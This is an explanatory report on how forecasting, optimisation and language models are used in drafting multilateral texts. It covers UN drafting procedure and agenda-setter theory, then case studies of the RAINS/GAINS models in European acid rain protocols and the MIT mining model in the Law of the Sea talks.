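# Forecasting and Generative Models in the Drafting of Multilateral Policy

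## How international texts are drafted and where models enter

Multilateral policy is policy that many states negotiate and adopt together, nearly always as a written text such as a treaty, a resolution or a decision. The bodies that produce these texts are called multilateral institutions, and they range from the UN General Assembly to a conference that meets to write one treaty. A mandate is an instruction from member states to a UN body. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements through which the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and their subsidiary bodies have issued mandates since 1946.

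Computer models have helped to prepare international texts for decades. The older ones are mostly forecasting models, which estimate future quantities or events, such as how much of a pollutant will fall on a forest. Since the early 2020s, diplomats have also had access to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can search, summarise and write documents.

These institutions' texts differ in legal force, so "legislative" describes their work only loosely. A treaty binds the states that are parties to it. Most General Assembly resolutions only make recommendations. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, lists the exceptions, which are decisions on the budget and on the UN's internal administration. These bind every member, including those that voted against them. The Security Council can bind states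 when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A European Union regulation applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. An error in a model can therefore become a legal obligation if it reaches a treaty annex, while the same error in an Assembly resolution may do little more than misdirect the UN's own staff.

### One text from concept note to adoption

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is a convenient text to follow because several of its early versions are public. WHO's member states set up a negotiating body for it in December 2021, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on UN talks. The state or chair that writes and revises a draft for the others is called the penholder. For this agreement, it was the negotiating body's Bureau, a small group of officers from different regions.

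The Bureau began with WHO's *Conceptual zero draft for the consideration of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body* (2022), which drew on five sources of input and carried a notice that it was not yet a draft of the agreement. A paper of this kind lets delegations argue about topics and structure before wording. The states then asked the Bureau, with help from WHO staff, to turn it into a zero draft, the first full text put before negotiators. WHO recorded that the zero draft would not prejudice any delegation's position and that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

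The Bureau released the zero draft on 1 February 2023. Within the month, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2023) attacked it on behalf of the advocacy group Third World Network in *Zero Draft of the pandemic instrument creates an "illusion" of equity*. Governments that shared the complaint had to propose line edits to the text. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO pandemic treaty*, delegations in the first two rounds could propose deletions, additions and alterations to specific sections, and had one week after each meeting to send written comments in English.

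At this stage a text usually fills with square brackets. In the process described in *Drafting Resolutions*, a United Nations guide to UN practice for student simulations, the chair takes the committee through the text passage by passage. If nobody proposes a change, the passage is provisionally agreed. If delegations disagree about a change, the chair puts the disputed words in brackets, sometimes with the alternatives side by side, and moves on. The second reading deals only with the brackets. All delegations can propose changes, but the sponsor or facilitator compiles them, and may circulate a compilation text between rounds showing who wants what. In the guide's invented example, a resolution praising Swiss chocolate, the EU and the developing countries' group both want to delete the word "Swiss", and several delegations hold back on another paragraph until they have checked with their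 health ministries.

Delegations remove many brackets in informal consultations, where they can try out wording without committing their governments. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how states arranged the October 2026 informal meetings on a Pandemic Agreement annex that is still under negotiation. The Bureau would organise the meetings, and co-facilitators (diplomats who chair on the others' behalf) would lead them where appropriate, to produce draft wording for the next formal session.

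When amendments accumulate, the chair may propose a new text that consolidates them or offers a compromise. The Bureau had done this by June 2023, when *Thematic Text Comparison* (Hosseinalipour and Morich, 2023) compared its new version with the zero draft. This gives the chair a good deal of discretion, because a delegation whose proposal has been dropped must then argue to have it restored.

The talks took 13 formal rounds and ended on 16 April 2025, with all 32 pages of the text highlighted in green to show agreement, according to the NZ Herald. States approved the text on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and adopted it by consensus the next day (IISD, 2025). The agreement is not yet in force. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) explained in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* that it must wait for the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. States now aim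 to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Consensus means that no delegation formally objects, even if some are not in favour. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a companion guide on decisions, explains that each delegation can extract concessions because one objection is enough to block consensus. It adds that where the rules allow a vote, a delegation that holds out too long may provoke one, and a majority that can win the vote no longer needs to keep those concessions.

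### Who holds the pen elsewhere

In the General Assembly, most drafts start with a single member state, the sponsor. The sponsor and its co-sponsors decide which revisions to accept until the draft comes up for decision, when other states can submit amendments. For larger negotiations, the Assembly's President appoints co-facilitators to lead the consultations. In the Assembly's budget committee, the committee's secretariat instead merges the wording that states submit into a first revision, according to UNITAR.

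Control of drafting is most concentrated in the Security Council. *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (Security Council Report, 2026) documents that France, the United Kingdom and the United States write, or help to write, the drafts on most of its files. The penholder, the member that leads the drafting, may show a "pre-zero draft" to the other permanent members before the ten elected members see anything. Elected members have shared more penholderships since 2022, but the three countries still choose when and with whom to share.

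Working by email can add to a penholder's influence. When the pandemic closed UN meeting rooms in 2020, the Assembly turned to a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Global Policy Forum (2020) judged that this amplified the penholders' role. An objection stopped the text, but Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020) reported that the President could then send it back to the same sponsors or co-facilitators for another attempt.

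### Why the first draft matters

Diplomats have long acted as if writing the first draft were an advantage. The three-country system in the Security Council developed partly to stop France, the UK and the US from competing to circulate the draft that would win support, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

Delegations have good procedural reasons to want to write the first draft. Passages that nobody amends become provisionally agreed, and a strong convention discourages delegates from reopening them. When a resolution follows an earlier one, the Assembly's submission rules require the sponsor to start from the old text and mark every change. Many resolutions change by only a few lines from year to year. Anchoring is a psychological reason, since a first number or text pulls later judgements towards it. Researchers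 have begun to test this effect with language models.

Negotiators also have little time. A Security Council negotiation over a peacekeeping mandate or a sanctions regime typically takes two to three weeks from zero draft to vote, and Security Council Report notes that penholders sometimes see a longer timetable as a tactical disadvantage because it lets others raise difficult issues. IISD (2026) reported that two co-facilitators in the General Assembly would introduce a nine-page zero draft on Friday 1 May 2026 and take written comments until Monday 4 May. Resolutions of the three main UN organs have also grown, averaging more than 3,000 words in 2024, nearly triple the length of 30 years earlier. More than 20 UN bodies issue mandates, and a delegate who wants to know what already exists on a subject may have to ask several offices. The United Nations acknowledges that this burden falls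 most heavily on small delegations. A mission with three diplomats will contest the paragraphs that matter most to its capital and let the rest through.

It is hard to say how much of a typical zero draft survives. *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* (Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard, 2025) points out that for Security Council resolutions the public sees the final text and the sponsors but not the redrafts, so outsiders cannot easily trace who introduced a phrase. First drafts can also be replaced, as the Bureau's own zero draft was within months, and a committee can reopen anything if it agrees there is good reason. The case for the first draft's influence rests more on the rules and on how diplomats behave than on any count of surviving words.

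### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power a person gains from being the only one allowed to make a proposal. In their model, designed for local budgets and especially school budgets, an official proposes a level of spending and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending is set at a fallback level fixed by law. The same analysis applies to a treaty clause.

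Suppose five states must decide how far to cut a pollutant, from 0 to 100 per cent. Their preferred cuts are 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90, and each state likes an outcome less the further it lies from its own preference. The existing rule requires a cut of 20. If any state could propose any number and a majority decided, 50 would win, because it beats every other number in a head-to-head vote.

Now the state that wants 90 is the penholder and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The state at 50 is 30 points from the existing rule, so it will accept anything up to 80, which is equally far away on the other side. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. The penholder proposes 80 and wins by three votes to two.

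The result depends heavily on the existing rule. If that rule were 40, the middle state would accept nothing above 60. If it were 0, the middle state would accept any proposal, and the penholder would get its full 90. The paper's central finding is that the worse the existing rule is for the middle state, the more the penholder can extract.

Multilateral talks depart from this set-up in two ways. First, other states can offer amendments. A motion to replace 80 with 50 would pass by three votes to two. Short deadlines and small delegations make amending harder, which increases the penholder's advantage. Second, most bodies seek consensus. If all five states must agree, nothing above 40 can pass, because the state at 30 would prefer the existing rule. But every number from 20 to 40 leaves all five at least as well off as the existing rule, and consensus offers no way to choose among them, which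 gives the number already in the draft an advantage.

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a setter who makes a series of proposals, each based on the policy left in place by earlier votes. They proved that the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even when the voters see what she is doing. The proof needs a policy space with room for deals, such as several issues or a sum of money to divide. The single scale above doesn't have enough room, since no majority would vote to move up from 50. A treaty with dozens of articles has far more, although its chair rarely has sole control over what states may propose.

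### What kind of claim a model makes

Drafters receive four kinds of model output, and each needs a different kind of check, although people often call them all predictions.

| Output | Example | What it claims | How a delegate can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Emissions will fall by 12 per cent by 2035." | Something will happen, ideally with a stated probability | Compare it with what happens, and look at the model's past record |
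| Scenario | "If every party cuts by 40 per cent and trade keeps growing, deposition falls by a third." | A result follows from stated assumptions | Question the assumptions and rerun the calculation |
| Optimisation | "These national cuts meet the target at the lowest total cost." | No other permitted choice scores better on a chosen measure | Change the measure or the limits and see whether the answer holds |
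| Generated text | "Each Party shall reduce its emissions by 40 per cent." | Nothing about the future; it is candidate wording | Read it against the mandate, earlier texts and any facts it cites |

A scenario can be sound even if its assumptions never come true, so a delegate who quotes one as a forecast changes its meaning. Optimisation involves a political choice that is easy to overlook, because someone has to decide what to minimise. Minimising total cost, for example, would produce different national cuts from minimising the burden on the poorest party. A language model composes text from patterns in the documents it learned from and the instructions it receives, so a fluent clause with a precise percentage may have no calculation behind it.

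### Four places where a model can act on a text

Models first enter the drafting process by supplying numbers, often before the zero draft exists. A model can calculate a percentage, fee or date that goes straight into an article or annex. The figure then looks like any other treaty language, while its assumptions stay in a technical paper that few delegates will open.

A model can also rank the policies and wordings that negotiators are considering (the option set) by scoring each one on cost or effect. This helps delegations that have no economists of their own. It also favours the options the modellers chose to include, because options left out of the model have no score to compare.

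Diplomats already predict whether states will accept a draft. The United Nations tells sponsors to learn a draft's chances before they table it, mainly by asking other delegations. An adoption prediction, an estimate of the probability that states will accept a given draft, would automate part of this work. It would supply the knowledge of voters' preferences that Romer and Rosenthal assumed their setter had. In the five-state example, a penholder that believes the middle state prefers 45 offers 70, which is 10 points less than that state would have accepted. If it believes the middle state prefers 55, it offers 90, loses the vote and is left with the existing 20. A cautious penholder would therefore lower its offer. An advantage of asking delegations in person is that they may also explain what would change their answer.

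Finally, a model can write the words, whether a whole zero draft or a bridging phrase for one disputed bracket. *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting (WebDebate #56 summary)* (Höne, 2023) reports on a panel of current and former diplomatic practitioners who agreed that AI would be able to help produce zero drafts, perhaps good enough to leave only a few words or phrases to negotiate. They added that such a tool might need to learn from failed resolutions as well as successful ones. By August 2025 the UN Secretary-General was proposing AI tools to help draft mandates. If a penholder asks a language model for a full article and the reply contains a target of 30 per cent, the model has also set a number, and delegations may spend the next two weeks bargaining up or down from it.

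## Optimisation models that set national obligations: the acid rain protocols

Europe's treaties on acid rain contain national emission limits that governments negotiated using the results of a computer model. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia from power stations, vehicles and farms enter cloud droplets and fall to earth, often in another country. It kills fish and makes forest soils infertile. In 1979, states on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The convention set no limits, but later protocols, which are separate treaties under it, did.

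The 1985 sulphur protocol required each party to cut its emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that the negotiators worked without an integrated model. An equal percentage does not account for where the pollution lands or what each country has already done, though it looks fair and is easy to write down. Ten countries had already beaten the target by 1985, according to *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster, 2010), a student paper from the University of Oregon.

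### How RAINS calculated national cuts

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), located near Vienna and funded by both East and West, began building the RAINS model in 1983. Like the models behind many climate scenarios, RAINS is an integrated assessment model, which combines economic activity, emissions, environmental effects and costs in one calculation.

*Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies* (Schopp, Amann and colleagues, 1999) describes the steps in the RAINS calculation. RAINS estimates emissions from the pollution controls in force and from energy use in 45 regions of Europe, split into six economic sectors and 21 categories of fuel. A table called the source-receptor matrix then gives the share of each country's emissions that lands in each square of a grid over Europe. The shares come from an atmospheric model developed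 at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute. Fixed shares work well for sulphur and nitrogen, since halving a country's emissions roughly halves what it contributes to each square. They work less well for ozone because of its chemistry, so the modellers had to fit a more complicated equation to each of 598 squares.

RAINS then compares the deposition in each square with the critical load, the highest deposition that scientists judge an ecosystem can bear without long-term harm. Critical loads vary greatly and are higher, for example, on soils formed from limestone, which neutralise acid, than on granitic soils, which don't. The comparison shows which ecosystems are at risk but doesn't predict how much damage they will suffer.

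The last ingredient is a cost curve for each country, which lists its abatement measures from cheapest to dearest. A user can run all this forwards, by choosing a set of emissions and reading off the effects. Or the user can set an environmental target and have the program search for the cheapest national cuts that meet it. In a simplified form that suits sulphur, let eᵢ be country i's emissions before any new cut, rᵢ its cut, cᵢ(rᵢ) the cost of that cut and mᵢ the largest cut that is technically possible. Let tᵢⱼ be the share of country i's emissions that lands in square j, and Dⱼ the deposition that the target allows there. The problem is then:

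Minimise Σᵢ cᵢ(rᵢ)

subject to Σᵢ tᵢⱼ(eᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ Dⱼ for every square j,

and 0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ mᵢ for every country i.

Most of these terms come from science, but negotiators had to choose the limits Dⱼ. Even the best available technology could not meet every critical load, so they needed an interim target. For sulphur they used "gap closure", which reduces the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere. If a square receives 10 units and has a critical load of 5, the gap is 5, and closing 60 per cent of it sets the limit at 7. The alternative is a single ceiling for all of Europe, which concentrates the effort on sources near the worst-affected places and requires nothing where pollution is already below the ceiling.

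Schopp and colleagues found that the need to hit the target exactly in a few difficult squares strongly influences who must cut emissions, while most squares usually end up better than their targets. In later work on ozone, the modellers let a square miss its target if other squares in the same country made up for it.

### Two countries and one lake

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 tonnes of sulphur. Half of A's emissions and a fifth of B's reach the same lake, so the lake receives 70 tonnes, but it can tolerate only 50. Cutting emissions costs 1 per tonne in A and 0.3 in B, and B can cut at most 80 tonnes.

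If both countries cut by the same amount, each tonne cut in both places keeps 0.7 tonnes out of the lake, so each country must cut 28.6 tonnes. Keeping one tonne out of the lake costs 2 in A (1 ÷ 0.5) and 1.5 in B (0.3 ÷ 0.2). The cheapest plan therefore cuts all 80 tonnes available in B, which keeps 16 tonnes out of the lake, and cuts 8 tonnes in A to keep out the remaining 4.

| Plan | A cuts | B cuts | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
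|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 8.6 | 37.1 |
| Lowest total cost | 8 | 80 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Equal bills | 17.1 | 57.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 34.3 |

All three plans protect the lake equally well. The cheapest saves 5.1 compared with equal cuts, but it nearly triples B's costs, even though A causes most of the damage. A could pay B the extra 15.4 and still spend less than under equal cuts, but the minimisation doesn't require this, so B would have to negotiate for the payment. A government that chooses "lowest total cost" as the objective is therefore taking a position on who pays, intentionally or not. Countries that have already fitted filters have mostly expensive measures left, so a least-cost plan also tends to assign more of the cost to countries that have done less.

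### What governments signed at Oslo

Before the 1994 sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo, negotiators were intent on another uniform cut, this time of 60 per cent. In *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, Hordijk and Amann (2007) describe how sample calculations gradually led them to accept cuts that differed between countries. Both led the work on RAINS at IIASA, so theirs is an insiders' account. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA for a range of scenarios. The one they chose would have left 7 per cent of ecosystems above their critical loads, compared with 30 per cent in 1990. Hordijk and Amann write that this scenario became, "with minor alterations", the basis of the protocol.

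The alterations were larger than that phrase suggests. Selin's MIT lecture *Case Study* (2013) gives the figures, which come from *Using computer models in international negotiations* (Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann, 1999).

| Plan | Cut in emissions from 1980 (%) | Annual cost (billion Deutschmarks) | Ecosystem area protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plans as of 1994 | 29 | 15 | 78 |
| 60% flat rate | 58 | 34 | 86 |
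| 60% gap closure (the model's plan) | 59 | 26 | 93 |
| Protocol as signed | 53 | 29 | 90 |
| Best available technology | 83 | 82 | 97 |

The signed protocol cut emissions by less than the model's plan and protected less land, yet it cost DM 3 billion a year more. The unprotected area was 10 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under the plan. Governments must have dropped some cheap, useful cuts during bargaining and kept more expensive ones. These figures are totals for Europe, so they can't be used to identify which governments weakened their own obligations.

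The Oslo Protocol was still a clear improvement on the flat rate, protecting more land for DM 5 billion (about €2.6 billion) less. Hordijk and Amann credit RAINS with saving "several billion euros" a year over the flat-rate plan. That phrase fits the model's own plan, which would have saved DM 8 billion (about €4.1 billion), better than it fits the treaty governments signed.

According to Selin, who also draws on Tuinstra and colleagues, governments trusted the model for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. Delegates trusted the institutions that did the modelling, the work took place inside the convention, and the modellers stayed close to the policymakers and used data that countries provided. They also compared three models. A British review, Gonzalez (2001), in *Transboundary Air Pollution*, lists ASAM and CASM alongside RAINS among the main models in the negotiations.

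National data need checking, because a country can gain by misreporting its figures. If B in the example reported a cost of 0.41 per tonne instead of 0.3, keeping a tonne out of the lake would look cheaper in A, and the least-cost plan would require no cuts from B. IIASA reviewed the input data with each country in bilateral sessions and put information online free of charge. *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, reports that an early version of RAINS ran on a personal computer. IIASA counted some 900 copies of the model delivered to governments, companies, universities and environmental groups in more than 50 countries, so a sceptical ministry could run it for itself.

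### Did the 1999 agreement need a model?

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set national emission ceilings for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds. It dealt with acidification, ground-level ozone and eutrophication (over-fertilisation by nitrogen) together. Nitrogen oxides contribute to all three problems, so cutting them to address one changes what is needed to address the other two.

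IIASA said that the agreement "could not have been negotiated" without a model like RAINS. It published this while the talks were still going on, so the statement was partly a forecast. In 2007, Hordijk and Amann made the narrower claim that the multi-pollutant approach would have been impossible without the model.

The narrower version is convincing, because nobody could work out by hand the cheapest mix of cuts in four pollutants across some forty countries and hundreds of grid squares. But governments might still have signed agreements without a model. They had agreed the 1985 sulphur cut without an integrated model, and Selin's verdict on that protocol is "Little science, but it seemed to work." They had also agreed separate protocols on other pollutants before Oslo, and could have continued that way, at a higher cost for the same protection. The United States legislated on acid rain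 before its integrated assessment was finished, according to *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*.

Forster's paper, written outside IIASA, is more sceptical about what the treaties achieved. It finds that members' sulphur emissions fell at about the same pace before and after each of the two sulphur protocols, and attributes most of the fall to other causes, including the collapse of Soviet-era industry. This comparison of trends is weak evidence, because cuts normally get harder as the cheap ones run out, so a steady pace could itself be an achievement. The paper also doesn't cover Gothenburg. Forster does accept that unequal targets probably made countries more likely to agree to the Oslo Protocol.

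Interviews with delegates in 1998, which Selin quotes, suggest that RAINS also helped change what the parties argued about. In 1985, parties stalled by citing scientific uncertainty. By 1994, they shared critical loads as a common language and argued about modelling methods instead of whether the problem was real. Selin asks students whether RAINS owed its success more to the process than to the model, and most of the reasons listed in the lecture concern the process.

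Hordijk and Amann don't compare the signed Gothenburg ceilings with a least-cost plan, so the model's influence is harder to measure there than at Oslo. Governments negotiated the protocol's 2012 revision with a detailed set of least-cost scenarios available to them. IIASA compared the agreed cuts with the pollution laws that countries had already agreed at home, and found that the cuts would improve air quality by less than negotiators had expected from full implementation of those laws.

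### How uncertain the numbers were

During the Gothenburg talks, industry and some countries worried about errors in RAINS. The modellers had tried to limit the effect of errors through design choices, such as giving less weight to extreme weather and comparing scenarios with each other instead of relying on absolute values. A fuller analysis, *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe* (Suutari, Amann and colleagues, 2001), came only after governments had signed. It traced errors through the whole chain, from economic activity to protected ecosystems.

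The method multiplies each input by a random factor χ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation σ, which is the input's relative uncertainty. Standard formulas then carry this uncertainty through each sum and product. Many errors partly cancel when sources are added, so national totals were generally more certain than the figures for single sectors. For example, if a country has four equal and independent sources, each with an uncertainty of 20 per cent, its total has an uncertainty of 10 per cent. Very little cancels if one power station dominates the total.

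The tendency of errors to cancel out helps less in the last step of the calculation, because each ecosystem is classed as either protected or unprotected. Where deposition is close to the critical load, a small error can change the classification of a whole area.

| Share of ecosystems unprotected in 2010 (%) | Best case (5% chance of less) | Median | Worst case (5% chance of more) |
|---|---|---|---|
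| Europe | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Germany | 4.8 | 13.5 | 37.3 |
| Czech Republic | 2.2 | 13.9 | 55.3 |
| Netherlands | 30.7 | 59.1 | 79.4 |

The Gothenburg negotiators used median estimates, so in effect they accepted an even chance of missing their environmental targets. In the worst case, Suutari and colleagues write, Europe would "massively fail" to reach the targets. They recommend that policymakers choose the level of certainty along with the level of protection.

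The ranges are rough because the analysis left out some sources of error, took its figures for critical loads from German forest soils and could include few correlations between inputs. The model's builders, who also wrote the analysis, call the size of the uncertainties the most uncertain part of the exercise.

It also estimates only how many ecosystems a given set of emissions would leave unprotected. A finance minister would want to know how much their country's obligation would change if the inputs were wrong, and that change can be large. Suutari and colleagues cite earlier work that put the error in the source-receptor shares for sulphur at 10 to 30 per cent. If B's share in the lake example were 30 per cent lower, at 0.14 instead of 0.2, the lake would receive 64 tonnes before any cuts. The cheapest plan would then be for A to cut 28 tonnes. B's obligation would drop from 80 tonnes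 to nothing, although the total cost would fall only from 32 to 28.

Real cost curves rise in steps, so obligations shift less abruptly, but they shift in the same way. An earlier sensitivity study of RAINS found that changes in boiler use and the sulphur content of fuel could alter results for individual countries while the overall pattern of cuts held. For ozone, the cuts the model required of a single country differed by up to 40 per cent depending on which year's weather the modellers assumed. A delegate could reasonably trust the model's plan for Europe but doubt the cuts it assigned to their own country.

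### GAINS and the current revision

In 2006 IIASA turned RAINS into GAINS, which also covers greenhouse gases. IIASA is the convention's official modelling centre. The amended Gothenburg Protocol has been in force since 2019 and has 28 parties, according to DevelopmentAid. The parties decided in December 2023 to revise it again, and GAINS is now supplying scenarios for the revision. They want terms that would bring in countries of the Western Balkans, the Caucasus and Central Asia that have not joined.

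The calculations now centre on human health as well as ecosystems. The main scenarios aim to halve deaths from fine particles by 2040, compared with 2015, and to halve the excess nitrogen falling on sensitive ecosystems. The *Chairs report* (2026) from TFIAM, the convention's task force on this kind of modelling, finds that the health target is feasible across the region and that the nitrogen target is feasible for most ecosystems, but not for four types of grassland.

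The choice of objective still shifts obligations between pollutants as well as countries. When the modellers added the ecosystem target to the health target, the cheapest plan allowed slightly more sulphur dioxide, because the extra nitrogen cuts had already reduced fine particles.

The model can be run with a "static" population, which ignores population change up to 2040, including ageing. Older people are more likely to die from polluted air, so if ageing alone would raise deaths by 20 per cent, halving the actual number of deaths would mean cutting the risk per person by about 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the static version. In December 2025, parties that want to use the modelling preferred the static version for setting commitments. *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, a report on that meeting by the environmental group AirClim, predicts that this will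 produce fairly modest new commitments for the EU. Parties had also not decided whether to protect the most sensitive ecosystems or those of medium sensitivity, a choice that would make a large difference to cuts in ammonia from farming.

The modellers have tested fairer ways to divide the costs among countries. TFIAM's *Chairs report* (2025) describes one that caps each country's extra costs as a share of its GDP. A cap of 0.5 per cent barely raised the total cost, but tighter caps raised it steeply, until the model could find no solution. Even with a cap of about 0.2 per cent, the most burdened country paid 100 times as large a share of its GDP as the least burdened. By April 2026 no approach to evening out costs had won much support, and the parties had asked for the cheapest plan for the region as a whole.

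The parties have been somewhat more cautious about relying on the model this time. Spranger (2026), who chairs the negotiating group, notes in *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* that the results are a starting point only for parties that wish to use them, and that each party decides which model run reflects its ambition. In December 2025 the parties paused preparations for negotiating national commitments so that governments could check the baseline, the model's projection of emissions under existing laws. For example, the Dutch government expects livestock numbers to fall, but the GAINS baseline does not include this decline, so their ammonia figures differ. Germany's projections leave out a class of particles that GAINS includes.

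GAINS is harder to inspect in one important respect than RAINS was when IIASA handed out copies of it. The energy figures in GAINS come from another model, PRIMES, and in 2025 they were not public. TFIAM warned that parties could not verify the emission estimates without them and asked the European Commission to release them. IIASA has built an online tool for comparing scenarios, but it can't itself alter the PRIMES projections or those for agriculture, which come from a third model. In 2026, parties were still asking for more transparency. The new cost-benefit model that runs alongside GAINS may be easier to examine, since Åström (2026), a co-chair of the task force, plans to put its code online. Its preliminary results, which don't yet include ozone's effects on health, show benefits above costs in every scenario.

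The first negotiations on national commitments were scheduled for October 2026. The convention's governing body meets in Geneva from 7 to 10 December to continue work on the whole revision. AirClim expects no agreement before the end of 2027, and TFIAM thinks the talks are likely to last until 2028.

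## Shared simulators and long-range forecasts: deep-sea mining and the Law of the Sea

The builders of RAINS worked inside the acid rain convention and used data that governments supplied. Negotiators on deep-sea mining instead borrowed a model that a university had built mainly for companies and American officials. They used it to design payments for an industry that did not yet exist.

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in December 1973 to write one treaty covering most human uses of the ocean. Part of the treaty concerned manganese nodules, lumps of ore on the deep seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Kikugawa (1999), in *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation*, traces much of the early interest to a 1965 book by John Mero, who estimated that the Pacific alone held 1.66 trillion tons of nodules. Mero expected no major problems in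 adapting existing equipment to mine them. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that states treat the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the "common heritage of mankind". The draft treaty therefore created an International Seabed Authority, which would collect payments from miners on behalf of all states.

In April 1978 the conference set up seven negotiating groups for its hardest issues (United Nations, *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups*, 1978). Tommy Koh of Singapore led the second group, which dealt with the payments.

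### Royalties and profit shares

The group's secretary described its work in a talk after the 1978 sessions (Pal, 2024, *Financial Arrangements*). Delegates had broadly accepted a structure with four kinds of payment. A miner would pay a small fee to apply and a small annual fee until production began. After that it would choose between a royalty on gross revenue and a "mixed" system of a lower royalty plus a share of profits.

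A royalty and a profit share can bring in the same amount in an ordinary year but divide the risk very differently. If a mine has revenue of $250 million a year and running costs of $100 million, and profit is simply the difference, a 12 per cent royalty on revenue and a 20 per cent profit share both yield $30 million.

| Revenue ($ million) | Profit before payment | 12% royalty | 20% profit share |
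|---|---|---|---|
| 312.5 (25% higher) | 212.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| 250 (as expected) | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| 187.5 (25% lower) | 87.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| 125 (50% lower) | 25 | 15 | 5 |

If revenue halves, the royalty takes 60 per cent of the profit, while the profit share still takes only 20 per cent. Many industrialised states wanted the Authority to share the miners' risk through a profit share. The socialist states had no concept of profit in their economic systems, so they wanted the option of paying a royalty alone.

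The timing of payments also mattered, because the Authority needed money early but early payments are expensive for a miner. For a company that requires an 18 per cent annual return, paying $10 million five years before its first income costs as much as paying $23 million when the income starts. By the time of Pal's talk, delegates were close to agreeing that these early payments should be minor.

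They had not agreed on amounts, which depended on how profitable mining would be and on what counted as a fair division. According to Pal, the miners and most of the industrialised countries looked for an objective measure, such as the rate of return a company needs, while Koh thought such measures were "pseudo-objective" and the group had to negotiate a political solution.

### Inside the MIT model

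A team led by J. D. Nyhart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had meanwhile built a computer model of a complete mining business. In *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, Doelling (1978) presented the model to an MIT club of companies and government agencies as a tool for playing "what if" games. He suggested that negotiators could also use it to see what their proposals would cost.

The model has almost 200 inputs, including water depth, distance to port, ore grade, metal prices and the share of the investment that the company borrows. It first uses the physical inputs to determine what equipment is needed. For a deeper site, for example, it recalculates the pumping power, the best pipe size and the cost of each. It then assigns each cost to a year, adds the revenue from metal sales, and subtracts interest and US tax to give a cash flow for every year of the project.

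From these cash flows the model calculates the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the project would exactly break even. If Cₜ is the net cash flow in year t, negative while the company is building and positive once it sells metal, the internal rate of return is the value of r for which

Σₜ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ = 0.

A company would normally reject a project whose return is below the rate it requires for a risk of that kind.

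In the base case, a company collects 3 million tons of nodules a year from a depth of 18,000 feet and ships them 1,750 nautical miles to port. It spends about $560 million before earning anything and then $100 million a year on operations. Sales bring in $258 million a year, including $171 million from nickel and nothing from manganese. The return is 18.14 per cent, and the company recovers its investment 5.4 years after production starts.

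These figures form a scenario, not a forecast, and Nyhart's team ran more than 100 variations to see which assumptions mattered.

| Change to the 1978 base case | Return (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.14 |
| Revenue 25% higher | 24.45 |
| Revenue 25% lower | 9.51 |
| Operating costs 25% higher | 15.07 |
| Capital costs 25% higher | 15.01 |
| Two-year delay between investment and production | 12.95 |
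| No borrowing, instead of borrowing half | 15.41 |

Even the base case was not obviously attractive. A company that required a 20 per cent return would have lost $24 million in present value. In the discussion after Pal's talk, McKelvey noted that risk-free US treasury bills then paid about 10 per cent and that investors in risky mines often hoped for 25 or 30.

### How a borrowed model helped delegates to move

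To test a proposal, an analyst can enter its fees, royalties and profit shares as costs in the years they fall due. Running the model again shows how far the miner's return drops and how much the Authority collects. A delegate from either side can then see how the proposal affects the other side. Koh reported that his financial experts had to agree on a set of assumptions before they could go any further, and the model provided the list.

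Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four complex negotiations in which analysts had used models, including the Law of the Sea talks. He found that a model which appears independent and credible can serve many of the functions of a human mediator. It can help the parties learn about the problem, shape the agenda, communicate and find deals that benefit both sides. It also provides "artificial common ground" on which they can test proposals. Sebenius adds that a model can let negotiators leave an entrenched position because the analysis has convinced them, without appearing to concede to an opponent. This is useful to delegates who have to explain the change to their governments.

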